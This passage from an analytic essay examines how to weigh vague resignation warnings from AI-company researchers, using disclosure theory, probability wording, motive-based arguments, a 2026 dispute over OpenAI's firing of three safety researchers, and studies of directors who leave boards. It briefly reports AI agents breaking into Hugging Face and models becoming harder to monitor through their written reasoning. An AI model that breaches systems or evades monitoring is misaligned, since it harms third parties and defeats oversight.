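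But these agreements don't cover everything. Sharma could have given his own odds of a disaster, with a date, without revealing a secret. The law can also override a contract, as California's SB 53 does for qualifying reports to the authorities. A leaver who is vague in public but gives a regulator names, dates and documents was probably protecting secrets. Secrecy becomes a much less likely explanation if he is just as vague when questioned under oath. But regulators rarely announce what they have received, and a leaver whose worry involves no breach of the law may have no regulator to tell.

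People sometimes know more than they can easily say. In 1993 the psychologists Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported on interviews with nurses who had noticed that premature babies were developing infections before tests confirmed it. Many of the nurses attributed this to intuition, but careful questioning brought out the cues they had relied on, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A safety researcher might similarly sense that a team has started to cut corners. But the nurses had cared for many babies and soon found out whether they were right, and nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting the end of civilisation.

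People who give a public warning aren't at fault for having nothing specific to report. Coxon more or less admitted that he had nothing specific when he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so readers don't have to wonder whether he was hiding something on that point.

Sentences in the same letter can be vague for different reasons. Sharma's remark about pressures seems vague because of secrecy, since he names two documents he can't share. One title is about planning for uncertain and dangerous futures, and the other is about using openness inside the company to support its safety work. Both sound more like proposals than records of wrongdoing, but that is a guess from the titles. The most likely explanation for "the world is in peril" is that he had no particular event in mind.

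### When silence should count against a speaker

Economists have worked out when an audience should hold silence against somebody who could have spoken. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made the classic argument in 1981 papers, and *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) summarises it.

Suppose inspectors give every restaurant a hygiene grade from 1 to 5, with each grade equally common, and restaurants can choose whether to display it. Customers who see no grade might start by assuming the average, which is 3, so restaurants with a 4 or a 5 gain by displaying theirs. Then only grades 1 to 3 are missing, with an average of 2, so the restaurants with a 3 display theirs too. The average of the rest drops to 1.5, and the restaurants with a 2 follow. Only the restaurants with a 1 have nothing to gain, so customers should take a missing grade to mean a 1. Economists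 call this process unravelling.

A former employee of an AI company who wanted to alarm the public, and had a damning test record he was free to publish, would publish it. If he publishes nothing, the public should conclude that his evidence is weak. This follows only if he can disclose evidence with little effort or risk, the audience can verify what he discloses, and everyone knows that he has evidence of some kind.

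In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye dropped the last of these conditions. If investors can't be sure that a company's managers know anything, managers with bad news can keep quiet and pass for managers with no news. The same reasoning applies when some people aren't allowed to speak. Suppose that 50 of 100 leavers are barred from speaking, however strong their evidence, and the other 50 are free to speak. The barred group's evidence has an average rating of 3. In the free group, the 20 whose evidence rates 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, stay silent, and the other 30 publish. The evidence of the 70 silent leavers then averages about 2.6.

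So silence should lower the audience's estimate from 3 to 2.6, whereas unravelling would have lowered it to 1. If only one in ten leavers were barred from speaking, the estimate would be 1.7, and if nine in ten were, it would be 2.9. In an industry where almost everyone signs a confidentiality agreement, a reader should mark a speaker down only slightly for leaving out secrets. She can mark him down much more for leaving out dates and odds, which he is free to give.

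An unpredictable audience can also keep people quiet. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) presents a model in which companies that aren't sure what their audience wants disclose middling information and withhold extreme information. It cites as evidence a study in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings tended not to disclose them. A leaver who can't tell whether people will thank him or call him a traitor may similarly hesitate to share explosive evidence.

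### How people treat missing information

Jin and colleagues tested whether people draw the conclusion that Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on. In their main experiment, 324 people played 45 rounds of a game. In each round, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or withhold it, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

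In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should have shown it. About 95% of those with a 4 or a 5 did, but most of those with a 2 withheld it. Withholding a 2 was more profitable because receivers guessed too high when they saw no number. Receivers understood that almost nobody would show a 1, but they underestimated how often senders would show a 2 or a 3, so they thought a missing number was higher than it usually was.

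Playing both roles did not correct this on its own. People came to behave as the theory predicts only when they switched roles and also learned the true number after every round. In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth tried two other changes over 30 rounds. They let pairs of receivers discuss their guesses for up to a minute, and in separate sessions they described the game as one about restaurant hygiene ratings. Neither significantly changed the guesses.

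If people read resignation letters the way participants read messages in these experiments, they will tend to overestimate the strength of a vague speaker's evidence. Learning the hidden number corrected this error in the experiments, but readers almost never learn what was behind a vague warning. The experiments don't show how large the effect would be for resignation letters, because every sender knew the number and was free to show it, while a former employee of an AI company may not know the facts or be free to share them.

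### Deliberate vagueness

In *Why Is Language Vague?* (2009), the economist Barton Lipman distinguishes vague statements from imprecise ones. "Between 30% and 60%" is imprecise but has clear limits, while "tall" is vague because nobody can say exactly where it begins. Lipman showed that in the standard models of communication, when speaker and hearer want the same thing, some precise vocabulary always serves them at least as well as a vague one. He thought the limits of human reasoning help explain why people use vague words anyway.

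Vagueness is easier to explain when the two sides want different things. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (2011), Marta Serra-Garcia, Eric van Damme and Jan Potters had pairs of people decide whether to contribute to a shared project. Only the first player, the leader, knew whether its value was low, middling or high. If it was middling, the pair did best when both contributed, but each player was tempted to let the other do it alone. The leader therefore had a reason to keep the exact value from her partner.

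Leaders who had to name a value often lied, calling a middling project a high one. Leaders who could be vague tended to do so when the value was middling but not when it was high or low. Their partners could therefore have worked out the value from the vagueness, but they didn't seem to notice. This resembles the mistake that Jin and colleagues found, although here the speaker had sent a message.

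It helps to look at where a warning becomes vague. Sharma describes his research precisely but the company's failings only in general terms. On its own, that contrast would be a reason to suspect that the failings were minor, but his footnote offers another possible explanation.

### "Likely", "could" and "serious possibility"

Many warnings depend on words for probability, which people interpret very differently. In 1951, for example, Sherman Kent's office, which wrote the CIA's national estimates, told policymakers that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When later asked what odds he had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour, which surprised an official who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

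Kent told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed fixed meanings for such terms. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", resisted the idea. People still interpret these terms differently. In a 2018 survey by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin for the Harvard Business Review, most readings of "real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%.

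Defining a probability term doesn't ensure that readers understand it as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, uses "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from one of its reports and asked what probabilities the authors meant. The answers were much closer to 50% than the official meanings, even among people who had the definitions in front of them, and they varied with the volunteers' views on climate change. Budescu and colleagues found the same tendency towards 50% in a 2014 study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Printing the numbers beside the words brought people's answers closer to the official meanings.

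Coxon's statement that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all" gives no probability. A colleague who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 90% could both agree with it. Two readers may trust him equally and still disagree about how alarming his warning is, because they assume different probabilities. Hubinger's "more than 10%" still leaves a wide range, but it excludes estimates as low as 1%.

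### Why a checked claim is worth more

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI companies are in serious trouble over safety, and that one person leaves each of the 1,000. Of the 100 people who leave troubled companies, 40 give a vague warning, and so do 180 of the other 900, because vague warnings are easy to give. A vague warning then raises the probability that a company is in serious trouble from 10% to about 18%. The probability will stay there, because nobody can investigate a vague warning.

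Suppose that 20 leavers from the troubled companies and 45 from the others say that their company skipped a particular safety test before releasing a model. This claim raises the probability of trouble to 31% before anyone investigates, because people with nothing to report are less willing to invent something that others can disprove. Investigators then check the test records and confirm the claim at 15 of the 20 troubled companies and 5 of the 45 others. Those 5 had skipped a test for some harmless reason. The probability of trouble rises to 75% if the claim is confirmed, and if it isn't, falls to 11%, almost exactly where it was before the claim.

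Checking a detailed warning matters more than the detail itself, which can persuade people when it shouldn't. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group's estimates were roughly three times as high, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone. Vivid detail may make a warning about AI sound more credible in the same way.

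A claim can also be specific and correct without telling readers anything new. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) supports his warning with named incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and links to reports on them. His argument is therefore easier to check than Sharma's, but readers who followed the news had already taken those incidents into account. His less familiar claim is that Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident "partly" through luck. Testing it would require the company's records of near misses, which outsiders don't have.

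### Rewriting a vague sentence

A reader can turn a vague sentence into checkable claims. Here are some things Sharma might have meant by "pressures to set aside what matters most."

| Possible claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| In the past year, Anthropic released a model before finishing a test that its own policy required | The policy, the release date and the test records |
| Managers overruled a written objection from safety staff to meet a deadline | The objection, the reply and the people involved |
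| The company moved staff or computing power from safety research to products | Staff lists and budgets |
| Most safety staff have dropped work they thought necessary because of deadlines | An anonymous staff survey |

Sharma's sentence is broad enough to fit any of these four claims, but he made none of them, so he would not be proved wrong if all four were false. If each had a 10% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be a 34% chance that at least one was. A sentence that fits any of them is more likely to be true than each one alone, but it gives the reader less information.

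Some vague sentences can't be made precise without first choosing a standard. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints Coxon's first post, in which he writes, "Neither company is acting responsibly." This could mean that the companies break their own published policies, that they take risks regulators would forbid in aviation, or that no responsible company would build such systems at all. Documents could settle the first claim, the second requires comparing estimated risks, and the third is mostly a moral judgement. "The world is in peril" needs a probability, a date and a level of harm, such as a 20% chance by 2050 of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

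A journalist could send such a list to the person who gave the warning and ask which items he accepts. If he confirmed one, denied two and said a contract prevented him from discussing the fourth, he would have revealed no secrets, and investigators would know which records to ask for. If he would not answer even about the items that no contract covers, his refusal would make it more likely that he had nothing specific to tell or did not want anyone to check.

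## Personal reasons and attacks on motive

People rarely leave a job for a single reason. A researcher who resigns with a warning may also have quarrelled with a manager, grown tired of the work or wanted to live closer to family. Learning of such a reason should lower our confidence in the warning, but usually by less than critics suppose. They often treat the personal reason as the real explanation and dismiss the warning.

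### How one cause weakens the case for another

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI company has a serious safety problem and, independently, a 30% chance that a particular employee has a personal reason to leave. Suppose also that 2% of employees leave with a public warning when neither is present, 20% when only one is, and 36% when both are. The 36% is the chance that at least one of two independent 20% events happens (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The table applies these figures to 10,000 employees, each at a different company.

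| Situation | Employees | Leave with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No problem, no personal reason | 5,600 | 112 |
| Problem only | 1,400 | 280 |
| Personal reason only | 2,400 | 480 |
| Problem and personal reason | 600 | 216 |

Of the 1,088 people who leave with a warning, 496 come from companies with a problem, so one such departure raises the probability of a problem from 20% to 46%. If we then learn that the leaver had a personal reason, only the bottom two rows apply. Of the 696 leavers in those rows, 216 come from companies with a problem, so the probability falls to 31%. Statisticians call this drop "explaining away", which means that finding one cause of an event makes another cause less probable.

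The probability of a problem stays above 20% because an employee with a personal reason is still nearly twice as likely to leave with a warning when there is a problem than when there isn't. If a critic establishes that a leaver had no personal reason, the probability rises to 71% (280 of 392), but critics who find no such reason seldom say so publicly.

To bring the probability back to 20%, a critic has to show that people with this personal reason would give the same warning just as often at a well-run company. That would mean replacing 36% with 20% in the bottom row of the table, so that 120 of 600 leavers came from troubled companies. Critics can't show this for most personal reasons, because those reasons explain why someone left but not why they gave a warning. A researcher whose partner takes a job abroad may have to resign, but the move gives her no reason to warn the public that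 her employer is putting their lives at risk.

Some personal reasons for leaving result partly from the problem itself. Employees who keep losing arguments about safety may burn out or fall out with their managers. Suppose that 60% of employees at troubled companies have a personal reason of this kind, against 30% elsewhere. A departure with a warning would then raise the probability of a problem to 50%, and news of a quarrel would lower it only to 47%. If the figure at troubled companies were 90%, news of a quarrel would instead raise the probability, from 54% to 57%. So it helps to know what a quarrel was about before counting it against a warning.

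### How well people make this inference

Psychologists have mostly found that people explain away too little, according to Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie's 2014 review of experiments on causal reasoning. Some participants didn't explain away at all. Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann (2017) found larger errors when participants read a description of the causes, as newspaper readers nearly always do, than when they saw examples of the causes at work.

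In the best-known experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) asked students to read an essay about Fidel Castro and rate the writer's real attitude from 10 (against) to 70 (in favour). When students believed that the writer had chosen which side to take, they rated writers of favourable essays at about 60 and writers of hostile ones at 17. When they believed that an instructor had assigned the side, the ratings were 44 and 23. The gap only halved, even though the assignment seems to explain the essay completely. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick (1995) pointed out that some gap can be reasonable, depending on how many writers a reader thinks would refuse to argue for a view they reject, or would do it badly.

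In public arguments about leavers, the opposite mistake seems at least as common. The experimenters supplied the other cause, but people in a dispute look for it themselves, and they look harder when they dislike the warning. They may also give too much weight to what they find. In two experiments by Ralph Barnes and colleagues (2018), participants read scientists' claims along with criticisms of the claims or of the scientists. An alleged conflict of interest reduced belief in a claim about as much as alleged fraud did. That's hard to justify, because fraud removes the evidence for a claim, while a conflict of interest only gives a reason to check it.

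### Fair and unfair uses of motive

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief false just because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is not a good reason to accept or reject a chemical structure, and chemists accept this one because of experiments.

C. S. Lewis named a related habit "Bulverism" in an essay from the 1940s. Its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, hears his father argue a point about triangles and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Lewis objected that "you must show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". His example was a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a lot of money in the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking can find out only by checking the figures. The man's psychology is relevant only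 if the sum is wrong, when it may help to explain the mistake.

Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, was more tolerant of personal attacks. In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) he described a "circumstantial" kind, which accuses a speaker of saying one thing and doing another. His stock example is a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. Evan Hubinger faces this kind of attack whenever someone asks why he still works at Anthropic if he thinks AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. It's a fair question about his sincerity or his reasons for staying, but it has no bearing on whether 10% is too high, just as the parent's habit has no bearing on whether smoking is harmful. Walton treated an accusation of bias, meaning that the speaker has something to gain, as a separate kind. He thought either kind could be reasonable in the right setting, such as when a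 court weighs a witness's testimony.

A court asks about a witness's motives because it relies on the witness's word. If a former employee claims that her manager told staff to skip a safety test, and nobody else has confirmed it, a grudge against the manager is relevant. If she produces the manager's email and the company accepts that it is genuine, the grudge is no longer a reason to doubt that the manager gave the order. But the grudge may have led her to pick the worst ten emails out of several thousand, and the remedy for that is to ask for the others.

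Jacob Coxon's motives hardly matter for his claim that senior colleagues fear extinction, since Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed that they do. His motives matter more for his prediction that control could slip by the end of 2027, which rests heavily on his judgement.

### The same test for companies and sceptics

Motive deserves the same weight when someone reassures the public as when someone warns it. An executive who owns shares has a reason to say that the company acts responsibly, and careless companies say so as readily as careful ones. The assurance therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and readers can ignore it unless it comes with something they can check.

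Sceptics have interests too. Nathan Lambert, who considers extinction too unlikely to discuss, supports open models, which anyone can download and run. He wrote in Interconnects that he feels "particularly exposed", because he expects severe restrictions on stronger open models if someone uses one to attack a company. Public fear of AI is therefore bad for his cause. But he disclosed this interest himself, and it doesn't weaken his argument that human decisions will slow down self-improving AI. He also concedes that the leading companies don't seem to watch their models closely enough. Since this wouldn't calm readers, he is less likely to have said it out of a wish to calm them.

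### Motivated reasoning in people who leave

A motive can also change what a person believes. The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can find reasons that seem good enough to persuade a neutral observer. A willingness to give up a fortune can show that someone isn't pretending, but it doesn't rule out this kind of reasoning, because people who reason this way are sincere.

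Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) found that being assigned a side in a dispute can bias how people judge the evidence. They gave pairs of people the same papers from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000, and offered a bonus for accurately predicting what a judge would award. Those assigned to argue for the motorcyclist predicted about $18,500 more than those assigned to argue for the driver. When participants learned their side only after reading the papers, the gap shrank to about $7,000. Similarly, a researcher who joins an AI company already convinced of the danger may find ambiguous test results alarming, while a colleague who joins convinced that the company does good may find the same results reassuring.

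Leaving may also strengthen the belief that led to it. Somebody who has given up a salary and friends has a reason to think that leaving was necessary. Jack Brehm (1956) had women rate household products and then choose between two of them. Afterwards they rated the product they had chosen higher than before, and the one they had turned down lower. For decades psychologists took this as proof that people persuade themselves they chose well.

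Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) found a flaw in experiments that ask people to rate products, choose between two of them, and rate them again. The first ratings are imprecise, and the choice gives more information about what a person liked all along. The chosen product will therefore tend to get a higher rating the second time even if nobody's taste has changed. Similarly, a leaver who sounds more certain after resigning may have been just as certain before but not free to say so.

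Statements made before the resignation help separate the two explanations. Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks before he left Anthropic, so he didn't invent his concern to justify leaving. The letter was much milder than his posts, though, so it can't show whether he already thought the companies were gambling with people's lives.

Grievance is harder to interpret. An employee who feels mistreated may start to see bad faith in decisions she would once have excused. She may also be the only person angry enough to report something everyone else has put up with. In the witness model from earlier, a grievance that makes her complain about anything raises *a*, the rate of false alarms. But one that overcomes her fear of speaking out makes her more likely to report a real breach.

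A group's beliefs can influence both people who leave and people who stay. Someone who leaves and whose friends all fear superintelligence will please them by giving a warning, and may never hear a good argument against it. An employee who stays at a company she thinks might kill everyone has a strong motive to believe she does more good inside. Both beliefs are comfortable to hold, but that doesn't make either of them false.

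### Cal Newport's explanation by ideology

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, published the day after Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Cal Newport offered an explanation that covers whole companies. Hubinger and Marks had written that they feared a catastrophe. They threatened nobody, so the title is unfair, but the essay contains a more careful argument.

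Newport thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of AI agent. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of developers use agents to write code, and OpenAI found no severe incidents when it scanned records of tens of millions of these interactions. The agents that worry Newport have hacking tools, a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, few limits on their actions and days to run without supervision. Newport believes that Anthropic and OpenAI would lose almost no expected revenue if they stopped working on these agents, and asks why they don't.

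He guesses that the answer is a "technological salvation ideology", a term he borrows from the writer Adam Becker. On this view, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and many of their employees see these agents as the best route to a superintelligence that will either heal the world or destroy it.

The theory does explain why people would keep building a technology that they say might kill them. It also fits the fact that staff at Anthropic, where such beliefs seem strongest, signed the July letter at three times the rate of staff at OpenAI.

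But a creed that promises either salvation or destruction can explain almost anything its followers say. If Hubinger had written that AI would cure every disease, Newport could have explained that in the same way. There are also simpler explanations for the race. Coxon attributes it to distrust of rivals, and one of Newport's readers suggested the software industry's old habit of releasing products quickly and repairing them later. Money is another explanation, and Newport's claim about revenue looks doubtful, because Anthropic's coding tools drove its growth in early 2026 and customers will presumably pay more for agents that can work alone for longer. As for the missing safeguards, a company that wants to know how well its model can hack has to test it without them.

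The theory also doesn't account for people outside that culture who worry. Most of the researchers in the 2023 survey worked outside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the median estimate was still 5%.

Newport avoids Bulverism because he has a separate technical reason for rejecting extinction. He argues that language models are too uneven and limited for agents built on them to become superintelligent on their own, which is a claim that can be tested against evidence. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which Interconnects calls a breakthrough, solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. This is evidence that the models are less limited than Newport argues, at least in mathematics. His essay also gives little support for dismissing Coxon, because he is just as angry with the companies, expects powerful agents to do great harm even without superintelligence, and wants Congress to consider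 acting.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, a dispute over motives began, with each side accusing the other of hiding the real story. On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that an investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information". The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct.

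All three worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

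On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which addressed the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The table combines their letter with their posts on X.

| Researcher | What the dispute is about | The researcher's account | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies during the investigation | His messages to METR, and the policies in force when he sent them |
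| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | IT requests and email logs |
| Balesni | Sharing material with people outside OpenAI | He was working on an agreement between companies, told his managers, and removed sensitive details first | The documents he shared, and his messages to managers |

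They also denied leaking information for an article of 1 September in The Information. The article was about new model designs that may make it harder to learn what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out. The three said the article had harmed their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

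OpenAI answered the next day. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It praised their work and called the outcome deeply sad. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the investigation "thorough". But ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give a more specific reason for firing them. Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason orally, not in writing.

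Both sides agree that the three researchers handled sensitive information and that two of them dealt with outsiders as part of their work. Wang acknowledges opening an email that she wasn't meant to see. The sides disagree about whether this conduct broke the rules at the time, whether the researchers did anything worse, and whether their conduct was the real reason for the dismissals. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the researchers' allegation that OpenAI fired them on pretexts, which OpenAI denies.

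The general statements on both sides are weak evidence. A company would deny punishing critics whether or not it had done so. Balesni wrote that he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, but people who lose their jobs often think the official reason is false, and some of them are mistaken. The details are more useful. Wang described requests to an IT department whose records OpenAI controls, so OpenAI could easily expose a false account. That makes her account more credible, although it wouldn't settle the matter if the investigation did find something beyond the email.

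OpenAI's refusal to give details should count against it only a little. Employers often say little about dismissals because of privacy rules and the risk of a lawsuit, much as former employees keep quiet because of exit agreements. A company that wanted to be believed could ask the three to waive their privacy, then let an independent person read the file.

A proven breach would not clear OpenAI completely, just as a personal motive doesn't refute a warning. It would make retaliation less likely, but a company can also use a real breach as a pretext to dismiss someone it finds inconvenient. To address this problem in employment cases, American courts consider, among other things, whether the employer was more lenient with others who did the same thing. Korbak and colleagues suggest that such people exist, since they describe their conduct as normal until the month before. OpenAI could answer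 by showing that it had dismissed employees outside the safety teams for similar breaches.

The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes an earlier case, the 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after a power struggle at the company. Aschenbrenner later gave his own account, which TheZvi's *OpenAI #8* treats as one side of the story. The two episodes could mean that OpenAI uses leaks as an excuse to dismiss safety researchers, or that safety researchers, who talk to outsiders more than most employees do, break strict secrecy rules more often.

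Some of what the three wrote doesn't depend on who is right about the dismissals. Their warning that models are becoming harder to monitor has support from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom they quote as calling this kind of monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Their fear that colleagues will now keep quiet is plausible on either account, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke have a reason to be careful. Silence from OpenAI's staff is therefore less reassuring after October 2026 than before.

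Their worry about outside auditors will be easier to test. On 12 September, Altman had promised independent evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees, and the three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to retreat from this promise. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Contracts that gave METR or a similar group the promised access would count against the theory that OpenAI wanted the auditors out, while much narrower ones would support it.

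An outsider can't tell from the evidence made public in October whether OpenAI acted fairly, and doesn't need to. The dismissals by themselves should hardly change anyone's estimate of how dangerous OpenAI's models are.

### Reporting on personal circumstances

Journalists have to decide how much of this belongs in a story about a warning. Under the code of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American body, reporters should weigh the public's need for information against the harm it may cause, and private people have a stronger claim to control information about themselves than public figures do. A researcher who posts one resignation thread is a public figure only in relation to that thread.

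A sensible rule is to report a circumstance if it would change how much a reader should rely on the person's word. Shares, a new job at a competitor and length of service usually meet that test. So does a dispute with the employer, if the reporter explains what it was about and asks both sides. A divorce, an illness or behaviour at parties almost never does. If the leaver has publicly mentioned a personal reason, a reporter can repeat it in the leaver's own words without speculating further.

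Guesses about mental health are the worst kind of personal explanation. The American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to give a professional opinion on a public figure they have not examined, and a reporter or an anonymous former colleague has even less basis for one. A company can also use words like "exhausted" and "erratic" to stop readers from thinking about a claim, so a journalist who hears them from a company source should ask for something checkable instead.

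People who dispute a warning should face the same questions. If a story mentions that a former employee still holds shares, it should also mention that the executive who calls the warning exaggerated holds many more. Putting each interest beside the claim it affects also helps. If a story opens with a researcher's dismissal and doesn't mention the test records she produced until ten paragraphs later, readers will probably have made up their minds before they reach the records.

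## How often insider warnings are borne out in other fields

AI resignations are too few to show how often trouble follows, or how often the people who resign turn out to be right. Other fields have much longer records. Economists have followed thousands of company directors who left their boards, and their findings show what tends to follow a departure even when the person leaving says nothing. Regulators and employers count how many of the accusations they receive are substantiated.

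### What a director's departure predicts

An independent director sits on a company's board but doesn't work for the company. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, followed 16,497 independent directors at 2,282 American companies between 1999 and 2010. The figures below come from this working version. The version published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2017 has the same conclusions.

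Most departures are routine, because directors retire. Directors over 69 were about three times as likely to leave in a given year as younger ones. Poor attendance more than doubled the chance, and joining another company's board raised it by about a fifth. Fahlenbrach and colleagues used facts like these to estimate each director's chance of staying another year, and they called a departure a surprise if that chance was above 75%. Their most careful measure also allowed for the company's size, recent results and other features, so that directors the company had pushed out after a bad year were less likely to count. By this measure, about 30% of the 7,154 departures were surprises.

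The table shows how much more often companies ran into trouble in the 12 months after a surprise departure.

| Event | Average chance in a year | Rise after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Company restates its accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholders sue, alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Share price has an extreme monthly fall | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a takeover that investors disliked | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

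Restatements rose by about 25% relative to their average, lawsuits by 24% and extreme price falls by 9%. After adjusting for risk, Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that these companies' shares also lagged behind those of companies without departures by about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a month. Nothing similar happened after departures that their model had predicted.

A surprise departure is a weak signal, despite the 24% rise in lawsuits. About 22 in every 100 companies with a surprise departure had at least one of these troubles in the following year, against about 18 in every 100 others. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would raise a prior from 10% to 12%. In October 2008, for example, the chairmen of Vodafone and Nokia both resigned from Ford's board. *The dark side of outside directors* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2010) quotes a newspaper report that the resignations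 revived doubts about Ford's stability, although the company said the two men left because of their other responsibilities. Ford did not go bankrupt the next year, although General Motors and Chrysler did.

Directors might leave because they see trouble coming, or a company might get into trouble because it has lost a good director. To tell these apart, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 directors who died in office. A death also deprives the board of a director, but not because the director foresaw trouble. If losing a director were the cause, trouble should also have followed these deaths, but they found no significant rise in bad events overall and no significant fall in profits. They concluded that most of the directors who left had seen trouble coming and wanted to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work.

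The test covered only 124 deaths and looked for rare events, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. There was some evidence that losing a director in itself contributes to extreme price falls. For lawsuits and restatements, the estimates pointed slightly the other way, which supports the idea that directors had foreseen them. Gocek (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, a digest of the published article, objects that the method relies heavily on a statistical model to decide which departures were surprises, when the researchers could have asked former directors. The model must have counted as surprises some departures due to illness or a better offer. Such mistakes probably make the signal look weaker than it is.

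Outsiders should learn even less from an ordinary researcher's departure from an AI company than from a director's. A director sees the company's accounts and belongs to a small board, while an AI company may lose hundreds of employees a year, most of whom know about only a small part of its work. People who oversee safety across a whole company are more like directors. According to Gocek, several surprise departures at once are rare but predict worse results, so it may be more informative when several safety overseers leave together.

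### Directors and auditors who give reasons

Directors seldom say why they are leaving. Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined 361 departures announced when there was no other important news about the company. Only two of the surprise departures cited a disagreement with management. Most of the others came with no reason or a personal one, such as too many commitments. Investors seem to have taken the surprise departures as bad news anyway, because share prices fell by about 0.4% to 0.7% around the announcements.

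The 2010 paper also summarises research on directors who do complain. Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen studied 181 who resigned in a dispute and insisted that the company publish their letters. Share prices fell at the news, and the companies performed worse over the next year and were more likely to leave the stock exchange later. The 80 companies were small, so the results may not apply to a business the size of Google. Michaël Dewally and Sarah Peck compared 52 directors who announced their resignations with 52 who left quietly. At poorly performing companies, younger directors with active careers were more likely to announce their resignations, perhaps because they had more future jobs to protect.

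Keren Bar-Hava and Dan Segal sorted 900 departures by the reasons that directors gave, and found that the risk of a lawsuit rose after every type, including those with no mention of a disagreement. They concluded that some directors had not told the truth about why they left. None of this research measures how much more likely trouble is when people who resign also criticize the company publicly. That would require comparing critics with people who left quietly at similar companies and counting what happened next.

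Listed American companies have to disclose more when they lose an auditor, the outside accountant who checks their books. Within four business days, they must report whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and any serious disagreements over roughly the previous two years. The auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with this account. Susan Shu (2000) found that auditors were more likely to resign from clients whose risk of a lawsuit had risen. Auditors have a selfish reason to resign, because investors may sue them too, but they also give up a fee and have seen the books.

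No comparable rule applies when the head of an AI company's safety team leaves. Under such a rule, the company would have to report any unresolved disagreement about safety, and the person leaving could confirm or dispute its account without having to publish a letter on social media.

### How often accusations hold up

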